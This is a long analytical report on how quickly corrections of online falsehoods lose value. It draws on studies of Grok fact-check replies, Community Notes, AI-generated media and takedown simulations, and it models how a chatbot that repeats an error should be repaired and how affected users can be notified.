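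Bobek and colleagues also compared Grok with X's Community Notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports that these notes reduce engagement with a post once they appear on it. Of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, 11.2 per cent drew a request for a note and 4.9 per cent had one written, but raters found only 18.8 per cent of the written notes helpful enough to display.

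| Event | Median time after the original post |
|---|---|
| A user asks Grok to verify it | 6 hours |
| A user requests a note | 7.5 hours |
| A contributor writes the first note | 10 hours |
| The first helpful note appears | 21 hours |

Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, so almost all the delay before its answer came from people. A typical tweet gets about three-quarters of its first-day views by the sixth hour. The posts that people ask Grok about are probably more popular and draw views for longer, so the share of views that came before its answer may be smaller. For 85.7 per cent of posts that eventually got a helpful note, a user had called on Grok before the note appeared. Many readers who asked for a check therefore had only Grok's verdict for several hours. Judging by Renault and colleagues' accuracy figures, that verdict was often doubtful.

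The two systems seem to work largely independently. Posts that attracted more Grok requests were not significantly more likely to receive a note request or a helpful note, after Bobek and colleagues adjusted for the post's popularity, topic and other features. But some note writers do consult Grok. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found that people writing notes on misleading pictures and videos named Grok more often than any other AI system, and some linked directly to one of its replies. A wrong reply that only 44 people saw could therefore reach everyone who reads a note citing it, although raters would have a chance to catch the error first.

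### AI-generated pictures and videos

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) compared the spread of AI-made falsehoods with that of falsehoods people make without AI. They examined 82,076 posts on X that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify AI-generated content from the notes, and found it in 7.3 per cent of the posts. On average, these posts drew 40 per cent more views, 48 per cent more likes and 17 per cent more reposts than the others. Much of the gap in views and likes came from differences in topic, format and account. After adjusting for these, the gaps were 12 per cent for views, 19 per cent for likes and 16 per cent for reposts.

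Chrysidis and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, from a collection that runs to January 2026. AI-generated images appeared among the most popular 1 per cent of posts 1.56 times as often as their overall share would predict, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as often. Likes accounted for more of their popularity than reposts and replies did. This matters for the speed of correction because a like doesn't pass a post on as a repost does, though the platform's feed may show a well-liked post to more people.

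AI-generated posts took longer to receive a first note. The median was 11.3 hours for AI videos and 9.1 hours for real videos with a misleading caption. Once someone had written a note, though, raters reached a verdict more often for the AI videos (36 per cent of cases) than for the real ones (30 per cent). Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws in AI videos may make the verdict easier. If so, this advantage could shrink as the videos improve. The researchers also found that automatic detectors had become worse at spotting AI images over time.

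The advantage in popularity may be partly due to sampling, because both groups of researchers could study only posts with notes. If AI-generated posts take longer to attract a note, more of the unpopular ones may never get one, and those in the sample would be unusually popular. Many of the AI-generated posts were also fairly harmless. Drolsbach and colleagues' language model rated 77 per cent of them as hard to believe, against 62 per cent of the rest. The older study *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) found 556 posts with AI-generated images or videos, which had drawn more than 1.5 billion views, but most were non-political and harmless.

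These studies also don't measure how far a chatbot's mistakes spread, and those mistakes are often much duller than a fake picture. The data on Grok's replies are closer to that case and suggest much less reposting.

### Private chats and word of mouth

Platform logs record a claim only once somebody posts it. In the Arizona story, a researcher with full access to the neighbourhood group's data could count the 3,000 people who saw the screenshot, but would not see the other 399 voters who got the same answer in private. If one of them told her husband, neither the platform nor the chatbot company would have a record of it. González-Bailón and colleagues point out that even Facebook's detailed data miss a user who copies and pastes a claim, or who reads it and later repeats it in their own words. People who get a fact from a chatbot may well do the same, since a date, for example, is easier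 to retype than to screenshot.

Researchers therefore cannot yet say what share of AI falsehoods people relay, or how quickly. The half-lives of posts can't answer this, because they measure how long a post keeps appearing in feeds. A voter who wrote the wrong deadline in her diary on Wednesday still has it on Monday, long after a typical tweet from that Wednesday has stopped drawing views.

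## Theory of how a correction loses value with delay

The harm a platform prevents by removing a post after an hour or a day depends both on the post's half-life, which measures how quickly people react to it, and on how many further reposts the prevented reposts would have caused. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) derives a formula that accounts for both. The formula describes a single post that spreads by reposting, so it needs additions before it fits a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer to one person after another.

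### The formula for a single post

Schneider and Rizoiu treat an online discussion as a self-exciting process, in which each post temporarily raises the rate at which further posts appear. They use a common version called a Hawkes process, after the statistician Alan Hawkes. Seismologists use the same mathematics for earthquakes, because one earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The rate of new posts at time t is

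rate(t) = μ + the sum of φ(age) over all earlier posts

Here μ is the rate at which people post without being prompted by an earlier post, and φ describes how strongly a post of a given age still prompts others. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) explains that the process can also be seen as a set of family trees. Each unprompted post starts a tree, and every post can then have "offspring" of its own, most of them soon after it appears. The area under φ is the average number of direct offspring per post, n, which is the reproduction number called R earlier.

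The formula then takes four steps.

1. As in the earlier calculation with R, the expected total is 1/(1 − n) posts if n is below 1. This is the sum 1 + n + n² + …, since the original causes n posts on average, those cause n² between them, and so on. With an n of 0.75, the total is four.
2. Suppose the platform removes the post after a delay D. By then it has caused n_D direct reposts, and it causes no more.
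3. Suppose the platform also removes every repost after the same delay, counted from when that repost appeared. Each repost then causes n_D others, so the expected total falls to 1/(1 − n_D).
4. The share of posts avoided is the drop in the total divided by the original total, which simplifies to

share avoided = (n − n_D) / (1 − n_D)

For example, if removal cuts the direct reposts per post from 0.75 to 0.5, the total falls from four posts to two, and the formula gives 0.25/0.5, or half.

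Schneider and Rizoiu applied this to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam from the second half of 2022. The median n was 0.75, and half of a post's direct offspring arrived within a median of 7.48 minutes. To find n_D for any other delay, they assumed that a post's influence declines as a power of its age. Under that assumption, the share of direct reposts still to come at age D is

s = (c / (c + D))^θ

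The shift parameter c is the short wait before people react, which the researchers set at 30 seconds. The exponent θ controls how quickly interest declines, and a half-life of 7.48 minutes implies a θ of about 0.25. If the post is removed after ten minutes, s is (0.5/10.5)^0.25, or 47 per cent. The post has by then caused the other 53 per cent of its 0.75 direct reposts, so n_D is 0.40 and the share avoided is 0.35/0.60, or 58 per cent. The same calculation gives 47 per cent for removal after an hour and 29 per cent after 24 hours.

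The last figure is surprisingly high, since a day is more than 190 half-lives. One reason is that interest declines slowly under a power law, so the number of reposts still to come falls by only about a sixth each time the post's age doubles. Another is that n is high, so each direct repost the platform prevents would have accounted for four posts, including itself.

This second effect also explains why late removal does more good for posts that spread more. Tweets with the hashtag #americafirst had a longer median half-life, at 13.97 minutes, but an n of only 0.44. Removing them after 24 hours would prevent just 13 per cent of the posts. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore advise the people who flag harmful content to focus on posts with an n above 0.8, for which removal could still prevent more than half of the total.

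For an error that spreads little, with an n of 0.1, even instant removal could avoid only 10 per cent of the posts, because the original makes up the other 90 per cent. The figure is this low partly because the formula counts the original post, which no removal can undo, although the paper describes its result as the share of offspring avoided. Counting only offspring raises the 24-hour figure for #climatescam from 29 to 39 per cent.

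### How much depends on late reposts

As with views of tweets, the half-life doesn't measure how slowly the second half of the reposts arrives. If interest declined exponentially, the reposts still to come would halve every 7.48 minutes. Removal after ten minutes would then prevent 54 per cent of the posts, nearly as many as under the power law. But removal after an hour would prevent only 1 per cent, compared with 47 per cent under the power law.

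The table below recalculates the #climatescam case with one assumption changed at a time. Only the first row follows the paper.

| Assumption | Removed after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Schneider and Rizoiu | 58% | 47% | 29% |
| Exponential decline, same half-life | 54% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Shift parameter of 5 minutes, same half-life | 57% | 30% | 4% |
| No reposts after 30 days | 51% | 38% | 17% |
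| Platform removes only the original post | 35% | 23% | 10% |

The shape of the decline barely affects the estimates for ten minutes but almost entirely determines those for 24 hours. The third row casts the most doubt on the paper's result, because the researchers chose the 30 seconds rather than estimating it from the tweets. If they had chosen five minutes, with the same n and half-life, they would have concluded that removal after a day achieves almost nothing. The fourth row shows how much of the benefit comes much later. Under the paper's power law, about 6 per cent of direct reposts arrive more than a month after the post.

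*SEISMIC* (2015), a method for predicting how many retweets a post will get, provides some independent evidence for a slow decline. In its Twitter data from 2011, users' reaction times were roughly constant for five minutes and then followed a power law with an exponent of 0.242, very close to the 0.25 implied for #climatescam. However, that estimate is based on only 15 tweets by people with huge followings.

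*Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie, 2016) found exponents from almost zero to 2.8 in a larger sample of 17,146 cascades. A power law predicted popularity better than an exponential decline, but no single exponent suited all posts. Two cascades about the same event each reached about 220 tweets, one over four days and the other in 12.5 minutes. A platform that took an hour to act could have shortened the first, but the second would already have ended.

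Data from Facebook suggest a tail between the two curves. If engagement declined exponentially with the three-hour half-life that Northeastern University reports, almost none would remain after 48 hours, yet 16.5 per cent did. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because a mixture of posts that fade quickly and slowly has a long tail even if engagement with each post declines exponentially. Pfeffer and colleagues found such a mixture on Twitter, where some tweets quickly stopped gaining views and others kept gaining them slowly.

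Very late removals on Facebook achieved less than the slow power law would suggest. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied posts by American news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Six days after the attack, Facebook began to remove older posts, but these removals prevented less than 1 per cent of the predicted engagement. Under the power law for #climatescam, almost 9 per cent of direct reposts would come after the first six days.

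In the weeks before the attack, Facebook removed posts after a median of 21 hours and prevented 21.2 per cent of their predicted engagement. For a later period, Edelson and colleagues estimated 24 to 30 per cent. These figures measure something different from the 29 per cent for #climatescam. They average over many removals, including early ones that prevented much more engagement than a removal at 21 hours would. They also count only engagement with the removed posts, not further posts that people might have made.

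A day's delay matters less on slower platforms. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimated half-life of 8.8 days for YouTube, which would leave 92 per cent of direct reactions to come after a day, even with an exponential decline.

### Other assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the platform finds and removes every harmful repost, and that each repost has its own deadline. If someone reposts the falsehood 20 hours after the original, a platform with a 24-hour limit removes that repost at hour 44. If the platform removed only the original, the share avoided would be n − n_D, which is 10 per cent after a day instead of 29 per cent. A chatbot company is closer to this second case, because it can delete its own post on X but not anyone else's.

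Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their model to ordinary discussions and used it to calculate what removal would do, without observing any removals. They assumed that harmful posts spread like other posts on the same topic. They tested a 24-hour delay because they took it to be the limit in the European Union's Digital Services Act. According to *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), which simulates removal delays, the Act requires platforms to act "in a timely manner" and sets no precise deadline.

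The estimate of n may also be too high. If a politician's speech prompts a hundred people to tweet within minutes, a Hawkes model with a constant background rate will attribute some of those tweets to one another. A platform that removed the first tweet would then prevent fewer of the others than the model predicts. There is still evidence of self-excitation. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) found that a Hawkes process fitted data on how often a user shared the same conspiracy theory again far better than models in which earlier shares have no effect.

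Averages also don't show how widely posts differ in the number of replies they get. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (2025) points out that such models usually assume a Poisson distribution of offspring, which makes a post with hundreds of replies very unlikely. The expected total is the same for any distribution with the same average, so the formula can't be used to estimate how much a platform would gain by dealing with those rare posts first.

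### A chatbot that repeats its error

In a Hawkes process, each false answer from a chatbot counts as a post that arrives from outside, and new ones keep arriving until people stop asking or the company fixes the chatbot. The model below extends the formula to this case. It is an original calculation with assumed inputs, not a published result.

Suppose that 500 people an hour ask a chatbot the same question, that it answers 20 per cent of them falsely, and that n is 0.1. The chatbot then makes 100 emissions an hour. With relays, each emission leads to 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11, falsehoods, so the total grows by 111 an hour. In general, the number of falsehoods after T hours is

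F = questions per hour × share answered falsely × T / (1 − n)

That gives about 2,700 falsehoods after one day and 26,700 after ten. Both figures include relays that happen a little later, so they slightly overstate the number in circulation at those times.

An error rate of 20 per cent is plausible for a question that chatbots find hard. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 per cent. If a chatbot consistently makes the same error on a particular question, the rate for that question could approach 100 per cent. An n of 0.1 is more of a guess, because nobody has measured how often people pass on what a chatbot tells them privately. The two similar-sized cascades that Mishra and colleagues describe had values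 of 0.12 and 0.16, and most of the others in their sample also had low values.

When a chatbot keeps repeating an error, the tenth day of delay in correcting it does as much harm as the first, as long as people keep asking at the same rate. With a single viral post, each further hour of delay matters less, because a platform that misses the first hours has already missed many of the reposts it could have prevented. A chatbot company that discovers an error on day nine therefore still has good reason to correct it quickly.

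Relays add only 11 per cent to the total in this example, and would add only 25 per cent if n were 0.2. If n were 0.9, each emission would lead to ten falsehoods, counting itself. For a sensational falsehood from a public reply bot, reposts could therefore matter far more than the bot's own repetitions.

### When people stop asking

Interest in most news questions fades, which limits how many people an uncorrected error can reach. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) measured how views of English Wikipedia articles declined after earthquakes, air accidents, killings, terrorist attacks and the deaths of famous people. At first, daily views fell exponentially at about 0.4 a day, a half-life of about 1.7 days. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that attention to hurricanes on social media declined more slowly,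 with a median half-life of about 5.3 days.

If questions to the chatbot fade exponentially at a rate b per day, the total after T days is

F = (2,400 / b) × (1 − e^(−bT)) / (1 − n)

where 2,400 is the number of wrong answers a day at the initial rate. As T grows, the total approaches a ceiling of 2,400 / (b × (1 − n)).

| Interest in the question | Falsehoods after 1 day | After 10 days | After 30 days | Ceiling |
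|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2,700 | 26,700 | 80,000 | None |
| Halves every 5.3 days | 2,500 | 14,900 | 20,000 | 20,400 |
| Halves every 1.7 days | 2,200 | 6,500 | 6,700 | 6,700 |

The total reaches 90 per cent of its ceiling in about six days with the fastest decline and about 18 days with the slower one. A repair after one day would prevent 67 per cent of the eventual falsehoods in the fast case and 88 per cent in the slow case. A repair after ten days would prevent 2 per cent and 27 per cent, respectively.

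The ceiling is somewhat misleading, though, because some interest persists. About ten or eleven days after the peak, Wikipedia views stopped falling exponentially and began to fall much more slowly, following a power law with an exponent of around 0.3. Igarashi and colleagues suggest that a small group of readers with a lasting interest remains after the casual ones have left. Because the exponent is below 1, total views keep growing without limit, although more and more slowly.

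Adding such a tail to the fast case produces another 5,200 falsehoods by day 300 if the tail takes over on day 11, or 7,500 if it takes over on day 10. That is roughly as many as in the initial burst, so a company that never makes the repair could double the harm. But the repair is much less urgent by day 10, when an hour's delay adds three or four wrong answers instead of 100.

Interest in a topic can also grow as a date approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting. If the number of questions doubled every day for the ten days before a deadline, about half of them would come on the last day. A correction made nine days after the first wrong answer would still prevent about half of the wrong answers, and one made months earlier would prevent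 nearly all. The researchers who found the Arizona error in June gave the companies the chance to correct it that early.

### People who have already seen the falsehood

A repair on day ten does nothing for someone who got the wrong answer on day one. To see what notice could do for them, suppose that F people have seen the falsehood and that a share h of them would act on it and come to harm if nobody told them the truth. Of those who would act, let a be the share who do so before the notice arrives. Let r be the share of the rest whom the notice reaches, and p the share of those it reaches whom it persuades. Notice then spares (1 − a) × r × p of the people who would have come to harm, so

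remaining harm = F × h × (1 − (1 − a) × r × p)

Suppose 40 per cent of people act on a falsehood before its correction is issued, the correction reaches half of the others, and it persuades 60 per cent of those it reaches. Together, these moderate losses mean that the correction prevents only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, of the harm. Experiments have measured how well corrections persuade people, but the 60 per cent here is only an assumption.

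The reach of a notice depends on whom the company can identify. In the invented Arizona story, the company could have messaged the 400 people who asked the chatbot but not the 3,000 who saw the screenshot, so a notice would have reached at most 12 per cent of everyone exposed. However, the askers were far more likely to need the deadline. If half of the askers and 1 per cent of the others would have acted on the wrong date, about 200 of the 230 people at risk would be askers, and a message could reach up to 87 per cent of those at risk. In the formula, r should be this share of people at risk, not the share of everyone exposed.

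How much harm a late notice leaves depends on how long people wait before they act. Suppose interest is constant, with 100 wrong answers an hour and no relays. Suppose also that everyone who gets a wrong answer eventually acts on it, after two days on average, with the same chance of acting in every hour. After one day, about 1,900 of the 2,400 recipients have not yet acted, so a notice could still help 79 per cent of them. After ten days, a notice could help more people, about 4,800, but it would come too late for about 19,200, compared with about 500 after one day.

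When there is a deadline, a correction loses its value suddenly. In the Arizona story, a message could have helped the voter until Sunday but not afterwards. A company that knows the deadline should therefore send the correction early enough for people to read it and reach the county office. An average delay of one day could be harmless if all the delays fall early in the week but do serious harm if they fall at the weekend.

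### Which inputs matter most

We can compare repair with notice using the chatbot that gives 100 wrong answers an hour, with an n of 0.1 and interest that halves every 1.7 days. The company repairs the error after three days, when there are about 4,700 falsehoods, and sends a notice with the values of a, r and p used above. If each falsehood has one reader, the notice fails to help about 3,800 of these people because it comes too late, misses them or doesn't persuade them. The table shows how this number changes when one problem at a time becomes half as bad. The table leaves out h, which would scale every row equally.

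| Change | People left unhelped |
|---|---|
| None | 3,800 |
| Error rate falls from 20% to 10% | 1,900 |
| Repair comes after 1.5 days instead of 3 | 2,500 |
| n falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 3,600 |
| Share who act before notice falls from 40% to 20% | 3,500 |
| Share whom notice misses falls from 50% to 25% | 3,400 |
| Share whom notice fails to persuade falls from 40% to 20% | 3,500 |
| All three improvements to notice together | 2,400 |

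Halving the error rate does the most good, because it prevents half of the falsehoods. Halving the repair delay is the next most effective single change. Fixing only one of the three weaknesses in how users are notified does much less, because the other two still limit the result, but fixing all three does slightly more than halving the delay. A company therefore wastes most of its effort if it writes an excellent correction but posts it where few of the affected users will see it.

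The order changes if the company discovers the error late. Making the repair on day five instead of day ten would reduce the number of people left unhelped by only 12 per cent, because most of the questions came in the first few days. The three improvements to notice would reduce it by 37 per cent, provided that the share who act too soon would still be 40 per cent without them. That share may be higher after such a long delay. If 90 per cent of the people at risk have already acted, even a notice that reaches and persuades everyone else can protect only the remaining 10 per cent.

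## Simulations of late removal

The formula for a single post ignores the possibility that many people start posts about the same false story, or that they respond to a removal by sharing something else. Simulations can include both. Their estimates of how much a delay matters vary widely, largely because the simulated platforms remove different things.

### A model of viral election stories

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, built a model from Twitter posts about the 2020 US election. Analysts had identified 430 false or misleading stories, such as the claim that Sharpie pens invalidated ballots. The researchers collected posts about each story and picked out bursts of activity, which they call events. Their model fitted 454 events well, and these events contained about 10.5 million posts in total.

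The model is adapted from models of diseases that spread mainly through a few highly infectious people. It moves in steps of five minutes and tracks "virality", a measure of how visible a story is across Twitter. At each step:

1. Some of the existing virality fades, and it fades faster as the event gets older.
2. The model adds the logarithm of the total number of followers of everyone who posted in the previous step.
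3. The result determines how many posts to expect in the next step:

expected posts = exp(α + β × virality)

Here α sets the baseline rate of posting, and β describes how strongly virality drives it. The researchers estimated these values separately for each event, then simulated all the events 500 times with and without each intervention.

In the most drastic intervention, the platform removes everything about a story and allows no new posts. This reduced total posts by 93.8 per cent when done within 30 minutes, and by 55.6 per cent when done after four hours. Because the removal is complete, these percentages are the shares of posts that would otherwise have appeared later. About 6 per cent of posts therefore came in the first half-hour and 44 per cent in the first four hours. A typical tweet gets half of its first-day views in 80 minutes, but a story lasts longer because new people keep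 posting about it.

In these simulations, an event begins when activity passes 5 per cent of its eventual peak. By then the falsehood may have circulated at a low level for days, so a platform that acts 30 minutes into an event could still have a correction latency of a week.

A milder measure, the "virality circuit breaker", did almost as well. It leaves posts online but limits their spread, for instance by no longer recommending them. Cutting virality by 10 per cent after four hours reduced posts by 45.3 per cent. The cut is larger than it sounds because the model measures virality in logarithms. Cutting the logarithm of a million by 10 per cent is equivalent to reducing an audience of a million followers to about 250,000. The researchers also simulated nudges, such as prompts to consider accuracy before sharing, by reducing follower counts directly. A 10 per cent cut in those counts reduced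 posts by only 26.4 per cent, even though it applied from the start.

Without intervention, the simulations produced about 10.8 million posts, close to the 10.4 million in the data. The match is good evidence that the model reproduces how these stories grew. But nobody has tested its predictions about removal on a real platform, where users might get round a ban on a story by posting screenshots.

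### Coverage against speed

The figures for removal assume that the platform catches every story. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated a platform that acts on only a fifth of events, and found that the benefit shrank dramatically. If the platform picks events at random, the average reduction should shrink in proportion to the share it picks, which gives these estimates:

| Share of events removed | Removal after 30 minutes | Removal after 4 hours |
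|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% fewer posts | 11% fewer posts |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 100% | 94% | 56% |

A platform that catches every event but takes four hours does about three times as much good as one that takes half an hour but catches a fifth of them. The faster platform would have to catch about 60 per cent of events to match the slower one.

A platform can do better than this by targeting the largest stories, because story sizes vary enormously. Suppose one story draws 91,000 posts and nine others draw 1,000 each. Removing only the largest after four hours would prevent about half of all the posts while acting on just a tenth of the stories.

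Speed mattered even less in the combination of modest measures that Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose. The combination reduced posts by 53.3 per cent, although its circuit breakers covered only 5 per cent of content and started after two hours. The platform removed a fifth of that content after four hours. These delayed measures can have contributed at most about five percentage points. Nudges and bans on repeat offenders must account for the rest, and neither requires the platform to spot a new falsehood quickly.

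Bans may achieve less than such calculations suggest, because other users can spread low-quality content in place of the banned accounts. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network whose behaviour they had matched to Italian tweets about Covid vaccines. They banned the five accounts that a ranking method identified as the worst spreaders of low-quality content, let the simulation continue, and compared the result with deleting those accounts' later posts from a simulation without bans. With the two effective ranking methods, the remaining users' resharing of other low-quality posts cancelled 21 and 12 per cent of the improvement expected from deletion alone, though the second figure is only borderline significant. This is a reason to doubt estimates of how much a ban improves the whole feed, but it doesn't mean that a particular falsehood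 comes back after a platform removes it.

### Removal while users keep posting

Researchers who audited takedown delays under the European Union's Digital Services Act simulated a platform with about 10,000 accounts that follow one another, write posts and reshare what appears in their feeds. About 1 per cent of what they post is illegal. Each illegal post has the same chance of being removed in any given hour, however old it is. If the average delay is one day, half of the illegal posts are gone after about 17 hours (the half-life), but 5 per cent are still online after three days.

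Removal cut the amount of illegal content and its audience by 95 per cent or more when the average delay was below nine hours. It cut the number of people reached and the number of views by about 60 per cent when the delay averaged one day, and had almost no effect when it averaged more than 46 days. The audit estimated actual average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Legal deadlines might not shorten these delays much, because most of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the post. The deadlines start only when somebody notifies the platform, and platforms already report a median response time of less than a day after that.

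These numbers are a poor guide to false claims, because copyright made up about 92 per cent of the YouTube cases that the audit could sort by type, and the simulation gives illegal posts the same appeal as any others. The simulation is more useful for understanding a source that keeps posting. The average number of its posts online equals the number it posts per day times the average number of days each one stays up. A reply bot that posts 100 false answers a day would have about 600 online at any time if the company deleted them after six days on average, or about 38 if deletion took nine hours. Repairing the bot would stop new false answers from appearing.

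### Warnings and labels

Platforms can also leave a post online and try to make people less likely to believe or share it. *Modelling and Evaluating Early-Stage Interventions for Mitigating Misinformation Spread* (2026) uses a compartment model, which divides people into groups, such as those actively spreading a story, and calculates how they move between groups. The model includes prebunking, which prepares people for a falsehood before they meet it, AI detection, which adds a label, and fast fact-checking. With moderate amplification by the platform's algorithm, using all three within 60 minutes instead of after 360 reduced the number of active spreaders by 45 to 55 per cent. Total exposure fell by only 16 to 33 per cent, perhaps because it includes everyone who had already seen the story. The comparison changes the timing of all three tools together, so it can't show which gains most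 from speed.

Furutani, Shibahara and Akiyama (2026), in *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread*, are more doubtful about acting early. From published experiments, they estimated that nudges reduce people's willingness to share a falsehood by an average of 14 per cent, prebunking by 20 per cent and a Community Note by 34 per cent. They then simulated these effects on a real network of about 15,000 Twitter users. Prebunking reached a fifth of the users, and notes appeared once a story had completed 80 per cent of its spread. Each tool alone reduced the spread by only 5 to 10 per cent, and all three together by about 18 per cent.

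This may be partly because users in this network follow about 290 others on average, so someone who ignores a story the first time may share it when another account repeats it. The model by Bak-Coleman and colleagues has no explicit network, which may help explain why even a 10 per cent nudge had a much larger effect there.

Furutani and colleagues conclude that, with interventions at their current strength, acting earlier or reaching more people would do little good. Their results seem more encouraging than that. When prebunking reached 30 per cent of users and notes appeared at 70 per cent of the spread, the combined reduction rose from 18 to about 25 per cent. Making every tool stronger by ten percentage points helped about as much. Still, their simulations show that speed matters more when an intervention is strong. Complete removal stops all further sharing of a post, so removing it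 an hour earlier prevents all the sharing that would have happened in that hour, whereas labelling it earlier still leaves most of the sharing in place.

### What a day's delay costs

The estimates for removal seem to conflict because they describe different actions and different kinds of delay. The table also includes Schneider and Rizoiu's formula and a measurement of real removals on Facebook.

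| Source | What the platform removes | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Every post about a story | 4 hours after the event begins | 56% fewer posts |
| Schneider and Rizoiu | One post and all its reposts | Exactly 24 hours after each appears | 29% fewer posts |
| The takedown audit | Illegal posts, while users add more | 24 hours on average | About 60% less reach |
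| Goldstein and colleagues | Individual posts by news publishers | Median of 21 hours | 21% less engagement than predicted |

Removing posts after an average of 24 hours can prevent far more engagement than removing each one after exactly 24 hours. If engagement with a post halves every three hours, removing every post after exactly a day would prevent only 0.4 per cent of the engagement. Removing posts at random times that average a day would prevent 15 per cent, because the platform would remove some of them in the first few hours. This may explain part of the audit's high figure.

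The models also differ in how long removing a story remains useful. In the election model, virality fades faster and faster, and the researchers cut each event off when activity fell below 5 per cent of its peak. Some events lasted only an hour, so removing the story a day later would have prevented nothing. In Schneider and Rizoiu's power-law model, a post can attract reposts for months. The election simulations probably understate how much engagement remains to be prevented later, since a quarter of the engagement with a story came after its largest event. Larger events led to more discussion afterwards, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect early action to reduce this later engagement by a similar proportion.

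The value of a late removal also depends on whether the source keeps posting. If it does, stopping it after a day can still help a lot, as with the chatbot that repeats its error. Deleting each post a day after it appears, without stopping the source, would leave every new post online for its busiest hours.

The Facebook data suggest that real removals often come too late for individual posts. Goldstein and colleagues found that 90 per cent of engagement came within 30 hours of posting. But their figure of 21 per cent probably understates what all of Facebook's moderation achieved, because they used data collected once a day, which could miss posts that Facebook removed within hours. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that moderation needs to work as fast as the algorithm that recommends posts. A platform could do this by moderating faster or by slowing its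 recommendations, the latter of which Goldstein and colleagues suggest investigating.

### Repairing the source

Repairing a chatbot is most like removing a whole story, because it prevents the chatbot from ever repeating the falsehood. The benefit again depends on how many wrong answers were still to come. If interest in a question halves every 1.7 days, as it did for news events on Wikipedia, a repair after about 35 hours would prevent 56 per cent of the wrong answers. The simulated platform had to act within four hours to prevent the same share of election posts. A chatbot company may therefore have more time than a platform, depending on how quickly people lose interest in the question.

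Coverage matters for repairs as well, since a repair may correct the answers to some wordings of a question and miss others. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers an hour and people would keep asking at the same rate for ten days. If a quick patch after one hour corrects the answers to half of the wordings, the chatbot would still give about 12,000 wrong answers over the ten days. With a complete repair after 24 hours, the total would be 2,400. With the quick patch at one hour and the complete repair at 24, it would be only 1,250, so a company should do both if it can.

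The percentages from the election model don't apply to private chats. Bak-Coleman and colleagues excluded stories about Dominion voting machines, which had long periods of heavy discussion, and they expected their model to fail when news coverage drives posting. People also ask chatbots questions largely because of outside events, such as an approaching deadline, and seldom because of other users' posts. A circuit breaker that limits reposts wouldn't help someone who gets a wrong answer in private.

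A company could instead make its chatbot decline the question and link to an official source while engineers investigate. If the chatbot was wrong 20 per cent of the time, this would withhold four correct answers for every false one. That seems reasonable for a ballot deadline, because the voter can still find the date through the link. It would be harder to justify for a minor error about the year a museum opened.

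Users may also turn to another source, much as the simulated users in the study by Verdolotti and colleagues reshared other posts. A voter whose chatbot declines to give the Arizona deadline might ask another chatbot that still gives the old rule. A company that looked only at its own chat logs would then overestimate how many people its correction kept from getting the wrong date.

A company with a public reply bot also has to deal with the false replies already online. If the bot is still repeating the error, the company should fix the bot first, then delete or correct the replies gaining views fastest. Deleting a month-old reply would usually prevent few further views, but it would stop people from linking to it as evidence.

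## Natural experiments with notes attached to false posts

A simulation has to assume how people react to a correction, but on X researchers can observe the reaction because the platform publishes when each Community Note appeared under a post. Some misleading posts get a note while similar ones don't. This creates a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare the two groups without having chosen which posts got a note.

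### How a note gets onto a post

At first, only volunteers in the Community Notes programme can see a proposed note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's evaluation of the system, X then uses a "bridging" algorithm to find notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree. In simplified form, the algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

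rating = average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) say these viewpoints closely match the political left and right.

A simplified example without the first two terms shows why a majority isn't enough. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right have +1. If 90 raters on the left find a note helpful and 10 on the right do not, 90 per cent of the votes are favourable, but a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5 fit all 100 ratings exactly. The helpfulness would still be 0.5 with 50 raters on each side. A note would score 1 only if both sides found it helpful.

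*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) gives the threshold for displaying a note as a score of about 0.40. The real score leaves out the average rating and the raters' leniency, so it isn't comparable with the 0.5 in the example. The algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. These rules make it hard for one political camp to push its own notes onto posts, but they also delay notes, and an accurate note on a divisive subject may never appear.

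### What happened after a note appeared

For *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, recording views, replies, likes and reposts every five minutes. Volunteers had proposed a note for each post, and 6,757 posts received one that raters found helpful.

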